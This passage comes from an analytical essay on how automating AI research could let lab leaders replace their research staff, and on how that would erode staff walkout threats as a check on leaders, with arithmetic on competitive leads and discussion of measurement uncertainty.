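Once the pace reaches 1.6, the lab can lose its research staff and still keep its lead. Until the pace reaches 2.0, however, that lead will be smaller than if the staff had stayed. Most published dates are for some version of parity, at which the lab would have about five months before its rival caught up.

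The largest slowdown a lab can accept without losing ground to its rival is 1 − r/p, where r is the rival's pace and p is the lab's pace with staff. With the rival at 1.6 and the lab at 2.0, that is 20%. If the rival moved at only 1.0, the lab could lose half its pace, so parity would be enough. If the rival also moved at 2.0, the lab would lose ground with any slowdown, so it would need to be very near supremacy to withstand a mass departure. A lab with no rivals could manage with adequacy if it could pay its bills while progressing slowly.

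How long the lead lasts also depends on where the staff go. If the rival hires enough of them to speed up from 1.6 to 1.8, the lead lasts 5 months instead of 7.5. But if the rival's own staff walk out too and its pace drops to 1.0, the lab, at 1.2, stays ahead. A walkout across the whole industry would slow every lab, but it would also remove much of the competitive pressure on each lab's leaders to give in.

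A short stall could do more damage than a lasting slowdown. If the agents made no progress for two months while they relearned what the staff had known, the rival would make 3.2 months of progress in that time. The lab would lose its lead even if its agents then kept pace with the rival.

Faster progress shortens all of these periods. If every pace in the example were five times as fast, the lab would lose its lead in about six weeks instead of 7.5 months. Forethought argues that once AI progress accelerates, a delay of months could mean an enormous gap in capabilities. But it also expects fewer labs to compete at the frontier, because training runs are getting more expensive, the first lab to automate its research might pull away from the others, and governments might merge projects into one. Forethought thinks a centralized government project could have a lead of many years. By the arithmetic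 above, such a project could lose its researchers at a much earlier milestone than a company in a close race could, and still keep its lead.

### Engineers, research leads and the last few experts

AI will make lab staff replaceable at different times. It is likely to take over coding first, partly because it can check so much of the work. Anthropic's engineers already direct Claude and review its code more than they type their own. People who mainly write code will probably lose their leverage before people who choose experiments. Among researchers, AI should match those with ordinary judgment before it matches the research leads.

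Job titles are only a rough guide, however. An engineer who has kept several of the largest training runs going may be harder to replace than a typical researcher. Someone also has to see how a lab's improvements fit together. Suppose one team finds a faster way to train that works only if the model stores its intermediate results in a certain form, and another team's improvement needs a different form. Each improvement passes its own tests, but the lab can't use both. Few people know enough of the whole system to notice such a conflict before an expensive run fails. AI might be good at this, since it can read far more of the code than any person, but nobody has shown that it can do this for a frontier training run.

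People with such rare knowledge could gain bargaining power as their colleagues become replaceable. Suppose a lab has 500 research staff and, as in the example, losing all of them would cut its pace by 40%. If they contribute equally, each accounts for 0.08% of the pace. If AI then takes over the work of 490 of them, and losing the other ten would still cut the pace by 40%, each of the ten accounts for 4%, 50 times as much as before.

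Ten people can agree to refuse an instruction more easily than 500 can, but leaders can also win over ten people more easily. Rose Hadshar, one of Davidson's co-authors, told Zershaaneh Qureshi in an interview that AI could make many of today's elites so much richer that they would have less reason to resist a concentration of power. A lab's last indispensable experts would probably own a lot of its stock. Their power would also be temporary. They would have a reason to keep what they know to themselves, and the leaders would have a reason to get it written down.

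### Would the leaders know?

A threat to leave works only if a lab's leaders believe they need the people making it. If AI could do the work but the leaders doubt it, the staff keep their influence. If the leaders wrongly think AI is ready, they may let people go and then discover that the research has stopped.

Benchmarks are not much help in identifying this milestone. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark traced the 50% time horizon from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in 2026. Yet in August, Lifland and colleagues still couldn't say what horizon, if any, would correspond to an AC. In November, Kinniment and colleagues concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure as they improved.

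Leaders therefore have to ask their staff, who may underrate a system that threatens their jobs or overrate one they enjoy using. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, only 3% of respondents gave answers with anomalies serious enough to justify removing them, but consistent answers can still all be too high, and METR doubted that the gains were as large as people reported.

A lab can also misread what its staff tell it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. METR agreed that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

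Import AI describes people increasingly using AI to write the tests and check the code as well, so they do less of the checking themselves. This saves time, but it leaves fewer people who know from their own experience how good the AI's work is. In a walkout, the lab would lose these people, who are its best judges of that work.

Lab leaders have better information than outsiders but are still uncertain. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speedup of at least 1.5 only six weeks before METR estimated 1.9. METR and Anthropic disagreed about whether Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for the pace of progress, even though a lab can observe that pace. A lab can't observe how it would do without its staff unless it tries working without them. A trial in one team wouldn't settle the matter, because that team's agents would still rely on code, computer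 clusters and advice from people elsewhere in the lab.

Outsiders might not learn that a lab had reached a milestone, or might disagree about whether it had. In October, FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its AI research thresholds before the end of 2027. It gave another milestone a 43% chance, largely because it was unclear whether a particular announcement would meet a requirement that the system be "autonomous".

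A lab that guesses wrong could lose its lead. Suppose the leaders in the example think there is an 80% chance that the lab would move at 1.9 with AI alone and a 20% chance that it would stop. The average is 1.52, only slightly below the rival's pace. But in the bad case the lead is gone in less than two months, probably before the lab could hire back the people it needs. Keeping people who turn out to be unnecessary mostly costs the lab their salaries, which are much smaller than its spending on chips. Leaders who care only about staying ahead would probably keep their staff for some time after AI could replace them. They might take the risk sooner if the staff were refusing to do something the leaders badly wanted.

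### Feasible, late or only on paper

Davidson and his co-authors argue that sufficiently advanced AI will make it feasible for leaders to replace the people they rely on. Their claim is about a level of capability, so it could still be true even if AI takes a long time to reach that level. Forethought estimated that if AI became as efficient as the human brain by 2030, companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies, each working around the clock. It expected competition to drive automation in AI projects, but said full automation wouldn't happen immediately.

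In the August 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson cited a military government in Ghana that handed back power after widespread dissatisfaction. The country couldn't function well without the cooperation of people outside the military. He thought sufficiently powerful AI might be able to replace those people.

Hadshar told Qureshi that it is hard to turn money into human labor. People have particular skills, may not want to do the work, and stop working together efficiently once an organization gets too big. AI can be copied for the price of the compute, though she acknowledged that compute could run short too. A shortage would matter especially at a lab, because a chip that is running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. A lab that replaced its staff with vast numbers of agents might have too little compute left to test their ideas.

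Some people who take AI seriously also argue for a late date. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Patel that there was perhaps a 10–20% chance over the next three years that AI would keep improving itself by many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of compute and roughly fixed data. He expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online games store, and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed, but his median date for full automation is 2040. His doubts are mostly about how far self-improvement would go and when AI could do every job. A lab could stop needing its researchers without AI improving itself that much or being able to do every job.

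Toner and colleagues report that some observers see AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. If those observers are right, AI will keep making researchers more productive without replacing them. A doubling of Anthropic's pace is hard to call mundane, but people were still supervising the work.

Partial replacement seems most likely in the near term, with AI doing nearly all the coding and routine experiments while a small group of people sets the direction. This could weaken the check on a lab's leaders almost as much as full replacement would, because the leaders would have far fewer people to convince.

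A lab might also announce that it had automated its research while people still chose the projects and rescued failed runs. OpenAI could meet its March 2028 target this way.

A more worrying possibility is the reverse, in which a lab keeps all its researchers, and their right to object, after it has stopped needing them. Hadshar described a similar situation to Qureshi, in which elections could continue while a small group made the decisions that mattered. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, engineers ask for ethical limits on the AI that will replace senior engineers, and managers argue successfully that the limits would harm productivity. Engineers can back up such a request by threatening to leave, but only while the lab still needs them. A lab that replaces people gradually can record what each of them knows before they go, and so avoid the sudden loss of a walkout. The remaining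 staff might not notice when their threat to leave stopped working.
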